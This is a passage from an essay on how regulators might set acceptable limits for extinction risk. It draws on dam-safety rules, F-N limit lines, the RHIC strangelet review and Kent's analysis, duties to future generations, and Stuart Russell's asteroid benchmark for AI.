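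Very small risks can't be measured, which is a good reason to keep very small numbers out of a rule, but not to treat everything below the floor as safe enough. If a dam failure would kill 1,000 people, any annual probability between zero and one in a million means at most 0.001 expected deaths a year, so an error within that range does little harm. For extinction, the same range means anywhere from zero to 8,300 expected deaths a year. AI also has nothing like the historical record for dams, which gives engineers a rough starting point.

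Cost was the other reason for a floor. By 2003 ANCOLD had raised its floor to one in 100,000, arguing that many old dams could never meet modern standards and would otherwise have to be abandoned, despite their benefits. The Bureau of Reclamation fears that without a floor, dams with a very low chance of failure would compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to fix.

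This can misdirect money even among dams. Suppose one dam has a 1 in 2 million chance each year of failing and killing 100,000 people, and another has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing and killing one. Only the second is above the bureau's threshold, although the first has 250 times as many expected deaths. The bureau partly guards against this by applying ALARP everywhere on its chart and treating the case for action as stronger when more people could die.

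Its version of ALARP still assumes losses on the scale of a dam failure. As an example of grossly disproportionate spending, it gives rebuilding an entire spillway to cut the yearly probability of failure from two in 10 million to one in 10 million. If the failure would kill 1,000 people, that would prevent 0.0001 expected deaths a year, worth £200 at £2 million per death. The same reduction in the risk of extinction would prevent 830 expected deaths a year, worth £1.66 billion before any disproportion factor.

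### Review in place of a number

New South Wales treated dams that could kill more than 1,000 people differently. Its Dam Safety Committee said it had little confidence in failure probabilities below one in 100,000, and that so many deaths would be a catastrophe on an international scale. If an existing dam of this kind had an estimated failure probability below one in a million, the committee would weigh the risk against the costs and benefits of reducing it.

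The US bureau followed this example in 2011, after trying to do without a cut-off. Its 2003 guidelines required engineers to estimate floods and earthquakes so rare that the results became unreliable, even after extraordinary effort. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Rationale Used to Develop Reclamation's Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011) rejects both kinds of cut-off. With a floor, nobody would have needed to consider reducing the risks below it, and a ceiling might have forced the bureau to close extremely valuable dams. The bureau instead wanted decision-makers to examine each case, consult the public where the stakes were high, and possibly add backup defences even if they were not cost-effective.

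In 2022 the bureau removed the special review area from its chart because it now wanted ALARP to apply everywhere. The flat line at one in a million remained, and it closely resembled the floor the bureau had declined to adopt 11 years earlier.

A review suits extinction better than a floor does, because officials can consider the size of the loss without pretending to know the probability. But a dam qualified for review only if engineers estimated its probability of failure at less than one in a million, and the bureau considered estimates that low extremely uncertain. An AI developer would face the same problem before anyone had discussed the benefits of its system. A regulator could avoid it by reviewing every system that might plausibly cause extinction, whatever the estimated probability.

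The outcome also depends on who conducts the review. The Bureau of Reclamation judges its own dams, but it spends public money and answers to Congress. A company reviewing its own AI system would have much more to gain from approving it.

People may also treat a number as binding even when it is called advisory. The bureau's first guidelines warned staff against turning the threshold into a rigid criterion, but over the years staff came to recommend action whenever an estimate fell above the line and none when it fell below. They also set priorities by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. The bureau responded by requiring a written case for each decision, with evidence about the dam's condition and the engineers' confidence in their figures.

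### The same line with different endings

The sloping part of the American dam line allows 0.001 expected deaths a year, or a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Regulators who all used this line for accidents of up to 1,000 deaths could still set different limits for extinction, depending on how they extended the line to larger accidents.

| Beyond 1,000 deaths | Extinction limit per year | Expected deaths per year |
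|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | 0 | 0 |
| Line continues at slope 1 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 |
| Ceiling that ends at one in a billion, as in Hong Kong | 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 |
| Floor at one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 8,300 |

Hong Kong chose how to end its limit line because it wanted to keep gas tanks away from tower blocks, and dam engineers chose theirs because they wanted to spend their budgets on the dams most likely to fail. Neither reason had anything to do with extinction, so an AI regulator that copied either chart would also adopt an extinction limit that nobody had meant to set.

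## Particle colliders and duties to future generations

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and again as laboratories built new particle accelerators, physicists had to decide whether to go ahead with something that might conceivably end life on Earth. The dispute over one of these accelerators, a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, led the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent to work out how improbable a catastrophe would have to be for the risk to be justified.

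Scientists at Los Alamos had worried that an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the whole atmosphere. Kent judged that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave convincing reasons why this would not happen. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but did not estimate it.

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. Buck reported that Compton had decided to call off the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had helped to show that the danger was negligible, about the figure. Bethe suggested, through a colleague, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far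 too large".

Bethe's answer rules out three in a million as an estimate of the risk, but Compton may still have meant it as the limit of acceptable risk. Buck's readers apparently did not object to the figure, and Compton never corrected the article. Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the most that the war effort could justify. With 8.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would mean 24,900 expected deaths from a single decision. That chance is also 2.5 million times the yearly probability that HSE's limit line allows for an event that kills everyone.

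### The strangelet scare

Brookhaven built its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to collide gold nuclei at very high energies. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not. He also mentioned a different danger, a particle called a strangelet, but called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes the irony that his attempt to calm one fear seems to have started another. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that journalists besieged the laboratory with questions, and that advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes.

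Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. If strangelets have a positive charge, as most calculations suggest, nuclei repel them and they are harmless. A negatively charged strangelet would be dangerous. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how it would attract a positive nucleus, absorb it and possibly become negative again, which would let it absorb another. Once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. The reaction might then continue until it had consumed the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

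Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger. Their revised report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, the stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make it. The panel thought each condition unlikely and saw no reason to delay. Sandweiss later led a search that found no strangelet candidates, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

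### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

The panel also wanted evidence that did not depend on theories about quarks. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei, which have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on its surface, at energies comparable to those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. If any had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be strange matter.

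Dar and colleagues found a gap in this argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, and any strangelet it made would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision. The Moon could therefore have survived even if slow strangelets are deadly.

They looked instead at rare collisions between two cosmic rays in space, some of which would leave a slow strangelet drifting among the stars. New stars would eventually sweep it up, and it would destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and could hardly have overlooked an extra 50 per cent of a completely new type. From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that a single gold collision at RHIC had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet.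 Multiplying by 20 billion collisions a year gives

10⁻¹⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year

or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the ten years of planned operation. Their statement that the collider could run safely for 500 million years is simply the reciprocal of the yearly figure, the time in which the bound would allow one expected catastrophe.

This argument would also fail if dangerous strangelets decayed after a tiny fraction of a second. One made in space would vanish long before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might still have time to start the reaction. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the supernova bound "evaporates" under these conditions, which they considered far-fetched. Kent (2000) examined several such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* and stressed that none weakened the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

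The table shows the bounds from the panel's revised report, as Kent states them, and those of Dar and colleagues. The last column uses today's population.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 83,000 |
| Moon, less cautious | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 16,600 |
| Supernovae, if the Earth's destruction is slow | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 16,600 |
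| Supernovae, main bound | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 166 |
| Moon, least cautious | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.17 |

The first version of the panel's report gave bounds from the Moon that were ten times weaker. It described two of them, one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, as still leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The panel then withdrew the description and said it would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

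Rereading the report in 2015, Kent guessed how the mistake had come about. On the panel's original cautious assumptions, if RHIC had a probability p of destroying the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 × p dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving would then be

e^(−10,000 × p)

The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC but is very weak evidence against an unlikely one. If disaster were almost certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would have been almost zero. But if p were one in 10,000, the exponent would be only −1, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Anyone who wanted 95 per cent confidence would have to accept bounds three times weaker than those the panel gave.

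Kent believed that the US government authorised the experiments partly because of the panel's original arguments. He knew of no attempt to get approval again after the revision, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still offered the first version. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable levels of risk before anyone proposed an experiment, and people with no stake in the result to help assess its risk.

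### Would anyone accept 120 certain deaths?

A bound is an upper limit on the risk, and the true risk may be zero. Kent proposes judging whether a bound is reassuring on its own by asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that large.

Whether the main supernova bound is low enough depends on whether 120 expected deaths are acceptable. The bound allows a 2 × 10⁻⁸ probability of killing the world population of the time, six billion people. That probability is about the same as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Kent argues that society generally dislikes gambling with lives and regards N deaths as at least N times as bad as one. If so, accepting this risk is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent was confident that RHIC would not have received permission to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit somewhere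 below ten.

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound, thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Safety engineers do the same multiplication for a chemical plant, and his comment, as Kent reports it, includes no reason for treating a collider differently. A better defence is that 120 expected deaths is only an upper bound, and that the theory of quarks makes the real figure far lower. If the theoretical case has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the supernova bound holds even then, the risk over ten years is at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 0.17 expected deaths.

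This is a respectable argument, but nobody had published it when Kent wrote. Kent also warned that the two parts are not independent, because the supernova calculation depends on theory. If physicists are wrong about strangelets in one respect, they may be wrong in another that undermines the bound.

### A line through a different point

To find a stricter standard than ten certain deaths, Kent turned to rules for burying nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk from a disposal site to stay below one in 100,000, and expected operators to go on reducing it until it was below one in a million. It set a separate limit of one in a million a year for rare natural events that could cause serious harm. Kent took the typical event to kill about five people and scaled the limit to the whole population:

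10⁻⁶ × 5 / 6,000,000,000 ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

To count as acceptable, the probability of killing everyone would have to be no higher than 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The upper bound for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) inferred from supernova observations, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, is two million times higher than that.

Kent does not mention F-N curves, but the calculation is a limit line of slope 1. It passes through five deaths at one in a million a year, which makes C equal to 5 × 10⁻⁶:

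F = 0.000005/N

With 8.3 billion people, Kent's limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. HSE's line, whose starting point is based on Canvey Island, has the same slope as Kent's but is 2,000 times higher throughout. The Dutch line crosses Kent's at 200 deaths and is stricter for larger accidents.

Kent's starting point is open to question. Most of the Board's figures protect a "critical group", the people whose location or habits expose them most. The group can have from a few members to a few hundred, and the permitted risk does not fall as it grows. Extinction threatens everyone equally, so a limit on each person's risk would stay at one in a million. Kent gets 10⁻¹⁵ by treating a rule mainly about individuals as a rule about the number of deaths. That reading fits the Board's limit on natural events better than its other limits. Starting from 300 deaths instead of five would raise the extinction limit to about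 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the aim is to limit societal risk, HSE's point is easier to justify, because HSE chose it for that purpose.

### Adding future people

All these limits count only the living. Kent thought that the lives of future people matter as much as ours, partly because an unknown successor seems no less important than an unknown contemporary, and partly because our own lives get much of their value from belonging to a continuing history. Kent supposed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years:

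10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is about ten million times the present population, so the limit falls from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year. Kent left out people who might settle on other planets, and including them would make the number of people larger still.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* similarly puts the future at 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of human life, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ lives of 100 years each. Carl Sagan, quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Human extinction*, wrote in 1983 that by one calculation the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for nuclear wars that kill hundreds of millions, which implies hundreds of trillions of people.

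Here are the limits on all three lines for different values of N. The second and third rows assume 130 million births a year.

| Who counts | N | Kent's line | UK line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8.3 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Also all future births, discounted at HSE's 2001 rates | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Also 1,000 years of births, undiscounted | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁶ |
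| The biosecurity paper's future | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| Kent's future | 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻³⁷ |

(Kent's own figure of 10⁻²² is higher than the one in the table because Kent rounded at each step.)

None of the limits is zero, because C is positive and so F = C/N^α is positive for any finite N. A regulator can solve the formula for N to find how many lives would justify a given limit. On the UK line, a limit of 10⁻³⁰ requires 10²⁸ lives. The limit approaches zero only as N grows without bound, so a rule of zero tolerance needs an infinite future, or some other loss that no finite number could adequately represent.

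Nobody knows how many people will live, so a regulator might set N to an average over possible futures, weighted by probability. The most optimistic scenario then dominates the result, even if hardly anyone believes it. A one in a million chance of a future with 10³⁰ lives adds 10²⁴ to the average, which far exceeds Kent's figure and lowers the UK limit to 10⁻²⁶. Even a one in a million chance that humanity lasts for ever makes the average infinite and the limit zero.

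Other dangers lower the average. If humanity faced a constant extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year from other causes, it would last another 10,000 years on average. At 130 million births a year, N would be about 1.3 trillion, and the UK limit would be 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Kent's future requires those other risks to be below roughly one in a billion a year. Oddly, a regulator who thought nuclear war or engineered diseases likely to kill everyone would therefore allow AI developers a higher risk than one who thought the world otherwise safe.

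### Three duties and a limit of 10⁻²⁰

In *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, the futurist Bruce Tonn (2009) derives numerical limits on extinction risk from three duties, which Tonn calls Fairness, Unfinished Business and Maintaining Options. All the limits are at or below 10⁻²⁰.

Fairness concerns what one generation may do to the next. Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society must care about the opportunities of at least the following two generations. Unfinished Business is the idea that humanity has begun things worth completing. One candidate is the long-term goal in *Futures sustainability* (Tonn, 2007), which is for life from Earth to settle a planet outside the solar system before the Sun destroys Earth. Finding a suitable planet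 could take thousands to hundreds of thousands of years. Maintaining Options means leaving later generations free to choose their own course, which extinction would make impossible.

Duties like these contain no numbers, so deriving a limit from them requires further assumptions. The next table uses invented assumptions to show how each duty could produce a yearly limit.

| Duty | Added assumption | Limit per year |
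|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Each of Kent's 10¹⁷ future people counts as much as a living person, on the UK line | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Unfinished Business | Humanity must have a 99 per cent chance of surviving the 100,000 years it needs | 10⁻⁷ |
| Maintaining Options | Humanity must have a 99 per cent chance of lasting as long as the Earth is habitable, a billion years | 10⁻¹¹ |

In the second and third rows, the limit is the permitted chance of failure divided by the number of years. For a limit of 10⁻²⁰ a year, the permitted chance of failing to finish the work would have to be one in a million billion over 100,000 years, and that of failing to keep options open would have to be one in 100 billion over a billion years. Both would require extraordinary certainty, and few people would say that a duty had been neglected because the chance of fulfilling it was only 99.9999 per cent. Fairness leads to very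 small limits more easily because the number of future people enters the calculation directly.

A limit of 10⁻²⁰ is also hard to use, because it is difficult to see how anyone could know that humanity meets it. *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a related paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concludes that humanity meets the paper's standard for human extinction "by chance, not by design", and that much work remains before anyone can estimate such probabilities over the 1,000 years it recommends planning for. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Ord's term covers some disasters that people would survive, but even an estimate 100 million times lower would be far above Tonn's limit.

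Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, ask what society should do when the risk of extinction is too high. They express the risk over 1,000 years as a lower and an upper probability, to allow for ignorance, and combine these with three ethical perspectives: no regrets, fairness and maintaining options. They consider six levels of response, from doing nothing to an extreme war footing in which whole economies are organised around reducing the risk.

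This is more useful to a government than a single limit because it allows a stronger response to a greater danger. If the upper and lower estimates of the risk are one in 1,000 and one in a billion, both far exceed a limit of 10⁻²⁰, so that limit alone cannot help a government decide whether to fund more research or reorganise the economy.

### Benefits, progress and other values

People who discussed the argument with Kent objected, among other things, that it counts the harm a risk could do and ignores the benefits. Kent thought this partly fair. The comparison with 120 certain deaths already takes account of benefits, because people would refuse those deaths even knowing what RHIC might discover. But the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ could be too strict, because basic physics might lead to a discovery that saves or enables many lives, and the chance of this need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. Kent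 insisted only that benefits can justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, which was how commentators had described the risk from RHIC.

This concession matters more for AI than for a collider. An AI system could add one in a trillion to the yearly probability of extinction but remove one in a billion by helping to stop pandemics. Kent's limit would forbid the system even though it makes extinction less likely overall. Including future people doesn't solve this problem, because they would benefit from the system too. A limit on the net change in risk would solve it, but would also let a developer offset a real danger with speculative benefits.

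Critics also told Kent that such strict limits would stop progress, since almost any activity might have some tiny chance of ending the world. Kent suspected that this objection was defeatist, because regulators already work with limits of one in a million, and physicists could have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC considerably through more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments. Kent accepted that caution might delay some experiments or prevent them altogether. If a consistent policy proved unworkable, there would be time to reconsider it once someone had produced real examples.

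The collider itself is an example in Kent's favour. Some people feared that RHIC might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Hut and Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had already happened where a disaster would have reached us. RHIC would add 2 × 10¹¹, so Jaffe and colleagues put the probability of such a disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Taken at face value, this easily satisfies even Kent's limit of 10⁻²². However, our survival is weaker evidence than the number of collisions suggests, because nobody could have lived to observe the opposite outcome. The bound also relies on a long record of natural collisions, and there is no comparable record for AI systems.

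Another objection was that survival is only one value among many. People shorten their lives for pleasure and adventure, and perhaps humanity may do the same. Kent called this arguable, but replied that risk policy counts lives because people share that value more widely and hold it more strongly than most others. Any other basis would need a consensus that does not exist.

There is a stronger reply, which is that mountaineers choose the risk for themselves, whereas almost nobody exposed to a collider or an AI system does. Other values might also tighten the limit, because extinction by strangelet would destroy all other species and the whole record of human culture. (Kent also rejected the suggestion that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the danger from asteroids.)

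### Do people never born belong in a count of deaths?

The N in an F-N curve counts deaths. If the accident happened, most of the 10¹⁷ people in Kent's figure would never exist, so it could not kill them. Adding them to N would make the graph count people who never come to exist as well as people who die.

Falling birth rates show how much Kent's count differs from an ordinary count of deaths. Tonn and Tonn point out that if the global fertility rate, recently about 2.2 children per woman, dropped below 2.1 and never recovered, humanity would die out. Nobody would have been killed, so this extinction has an N of zero on an ordinary F-N graph, but on Kent's count it is about as bad as extinction caused by a strangelet. A regulator who applied Kent's count consistently would also have to treat a housing shortage that led couples to have 1,000 fewer children as comparable to an explosion that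 killed 1,000 people, though hardly anyone believes the two are comparable.

Kent found some support in the Radiological Protection Board's guidelines, which give people living at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive now. But the Board was thinking of people who will exist and might drink contaminated water. A duty to protect whoever lives in the year 3000 does not imply a duty to ensure that anyone is alive then. Kent acknowledged this difficulty by asking who loses when future people never come into being. Kent answered that those possible people lose their existence and we lose our descendants, but conceded that both parts of the answer raised problems.

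Philosophers disagree about whether to count future people, and the answer would change the limit. Many hold what John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends a version of it on which, all else being equal, the world is exactly as good if a couple decides against a third child as it would have been with the child. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably object to it. She argues that people who never exist cannot object, so extinction is wrong only because of the suffering, death and psychological trauma of people who do exist. On either view, N stays at 8.3 billion.

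Kellis and Torres (2025), in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?*, distinguish equivalence views, which hold that extinction is not importantly different from a comparable catastrophe with survivors, from further-loss views, which hold that it is. Anyone who holds a further-loss view has to decide how much to add to N for the future. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks that creating a happy person may benefit that person, and that this may be at least a weak reason to do it. Even a very weak reason would lower the limit. If each of Kent's future people counted for a millionth of a living person, they would add 100 billion to N, and the UK limit would fall from 1.2 × 10⁻¹² to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴.

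Knutzen's main argument is that extinction would be bad because it would cut off the development of human culture, which has been very quick and seems to be near the beginning of what it could achieve. Knutzen adds that the tasks that give us a reason to continue must be ones that make life worth living, such as finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. Feeding everyone may be more urgent, but it matters only on the assumption that there will be people to feed. Because the argument does not depend on counting people, someone who is neutral about adding lives could accept it and still want a stricter limit for extinction than for a disaster with survivors. However, the loss does not grow with the number of people, so it gives no value for N. A regulator would have to add it separately and state how many deaths it was equivalent to.

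Kent believed that policy should follow the majority view, but in 2003 did not know what that view was. Kent suggested asking whether people thought the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* later reported that members of the public, when asked this kind of question, did not generally judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. Respondents may not have thought about the distant future, which is different from deciding that it doesn't matter. But a regulator that took their answers at face value would leave future people out of N, and the UK limit would be 12 million times higher than with Kent's count.

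## The asteroid benchmark for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed an extinction limit of about one in 100 million a year, meant to match the risk from asteroids. With 8.3 billion people alive, this limit allows 83 expected deaths a year, which is 8,300 times what HSE's limit line allows. Although his limit is more lenient than HSE's, Russell uses it to argue that AI companies are taking far too much risk.

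Russell gave the figure on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit company. Russell was asked whether any scientifically reliable method could put a percentage on the extinction risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every respect. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell replied that the risk should be "comparable or better than the background risk" from "asteroids and so on". Russell said that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year, and that nothing the companies' chiefs had said suggested the risk from AI was anywhere near that low.

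Russell also wants developers to bear the burden of proof. In *Germansplaining*, Koch describes a Munich talk in which Russell said developers should have to show, before releasing a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold.

### The case for the comparison

An asteroid that wiped out humanity would kill as many people as an AI system that did so, and would destroy the same future. A regulator can therefore limit the probability of extinction from AI to that of extinction from an asteroid without choosing a slope or a constant C, or counting unborn people. Unlike the limit lines, this benchmark allows someone who thinks the lost future is a million times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive to agree on the limit with someone who gives the future no weight, because the weight applies equally to both risks.

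The benchmark is also easy to understand. Most people know that a huge asteroid could hit the Earth, and they get on with their lives, whereas few can form an opinion about a probability like 10⁻¹⁵. At Russell's limit, the chance of extinction over a century would be one in a million, and each person's yearly risk would be a hundredth of HSE's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk.

HSE also defended its threshold of one in a million a year by comparing it with an existing risk. That threshold is only a ten-thousandth of a person's ordinary yearly risk of death, whereas Russell would let the risk from AI equal the risk from asteroids. An extinction limit set at a ten-thousandth of the asteroid risk would be 10⁻¹² a year. This is close to the 1.2 × 10⁻¹² from HSE's limit line, but the agreement is a coincidence.

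Whether doubling the asteroid risk is a small increase depends on how long the AI risk lasts. If asteroids were the only other danger, humanity could expect to survive for 100 million years without AI, and for 50 million years if the AI risk stayed at Russell's limit throughout. Russell expects the danger to last. In a newspaper interview (Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*), he compares a future with superhuman AI to the whole world boarding a plane that never lands.

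### How large is the asteroid risk?

Kent cites a 1994 estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. This is roughly consistent with the geological record, since an asteroid of about that size killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. The annual frequency of such impacts, one in 100 million, equals the frequency of human extinction only if an impact would certainly kill everyone.

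Kent thought it very plausible that humans would be among the species lost, and allowed another factor of ten for doubt. That gives a natural extinction risk between one in a billion and one in 100 million a year, with Russell's figure at the top of the range. Birds, crocodiles and small mammals survived the last such impact, and people could use shelters and stored food. If the chance that nobody survives is only one in 100, the benchmark falls to one in 10 billion a year.

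These are averages over geological time. Astronomers have catalogued nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century, though comets from the outer solar system are harder to predict. The current annual risk is therefore below the long-run average, and a regulator would have to decide whether the risk from AI should match the average or the current level.

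Russell's phrase "and so on" is a bigger problem, because it could include supervolcanoes and every other natural danger. Our species has lasted for about 300,000 years, which rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a constant natural risk above roughly one in 100,000 a year, but not one much lower than that. The benchmark can vary a million-fold depending on what counts as background.

| Background risk that AI must match | Limit per year | Expected deaths per year |
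|---|---|---|
| Highest natural risk consistent with 300,000 years of survival | 10⁻⁵ | 83,000 |
| Impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid, certain to kill everyone | 10⁻⁸ | 83 |
| The same impact, with a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone | 10⁻⁹ | 8.3 |
| As above, if tracking shows the current risk is 100 times lower | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.083 |

The hundredfold reduction in the last row is invented, to show how much the choice between present and average risk could matter.

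### Kent's objection

Physicists had considered the same benchmark for colliders. Around 2000, several people involved in policy at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test" as a way to justify the risk bounds for their experiments. As Kent describes the test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year. A more conservative version requires the risk to be far below that. The main supernova bound for Brookhaven's collider, two in a billion a year, is slightly too high for even the less conservative version, but it is well below Russell's limit.

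Kent found the reasoning behind the test unconvincing because an unavoidable risk does not entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent would get little sympathy for arguing that this number was negligible compared with natural deaths.

Russell makes much the same complaint against AI companies. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports his warning that their race could risk human extinction, and in Whitworth's interview Russell asks what right they have to take that risk "without asking us". Taking the limit from asteroids is therefore a little odd, because no one chooses to create the asteroid risk.

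Kent also pointed out that people need not accept the asteroid risk, since scientists were already considering countermeasures. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, by crashing a spacecraft into it. A 10-kilometre asteroid has roughly a quarter of a million times the volume, so the test does not prove that anyone could deflect one. Still, governments are paying to reduce the natural risk, which suggests they do not consider it small enough to ignore.

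Another problem is that the benchmark would change with governments' ability to deflect asteroids, even if nothing about AI changed. AI developers would have to meet a stricter limit if governments built a reliable defence, and could take more risk if governments let it decay.

Kent did not reject the test outright, because many thoughtful people found some version of it reasonable. But he held that nobody could legitimately use it to justify a catastrophe risk until it was clear that most people agreed with it. When Russell says what the human race would accept, he is claiming that such agreement exists, or would if people were asked. Surveys would have trouble confirming that claim, because the Dutch respondents who could not tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 are unlikely to have a settled view on 1 in 100 million.

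These objections weaken the case of a developer who claims permission to go ahead because its system is no more dangerous than an asteroid, but they matter much less to Russell's point that AI fails a lenient test and would therefore fail every stricter one. Russell may not regard one in 100 million as a permitted level of risk. Asked about regulation by Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said that the acceptable level for human extinction would presumably be "zero", but conceded that countries with powerful weapons accept some risk of destroying whole nations. Russell might mean one in 100 million as a practical stand-in for zero, but has not reconciled the two figures.

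### The route through nuclear meltdowns

In Whitworth's interview, Russell reaches a similar number without mentioning asteroids. Russell argues that if one in 10 million a year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the limit for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. That is 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown.

The number of deaths grows far more than that. If a meltdown kills 1,000 people, extinction kills 8.3 million times as many, so a limit line of slope 1 would be 8.3 million times stricter for extinction. The lines in the next table pass through one in 10 million a year at different assumed death tolls. The last column gives the slope needed to reach Russell's range.

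| Deaths in a meltdown | Extinction limit, slope 1 | Extinction limit, slope 2 | Slope implied by Russell's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.17 to 0.34 |

Any slope below 1 lets expected deaths rise as accidents get bigger. A meltdown that kills 1,000 people once in 10 million years means 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while a one in 100 million chance of extinction each year means 83. A line of slope 1 would give Russell's range only if the meltdown killed between 83 million and 830 million people.

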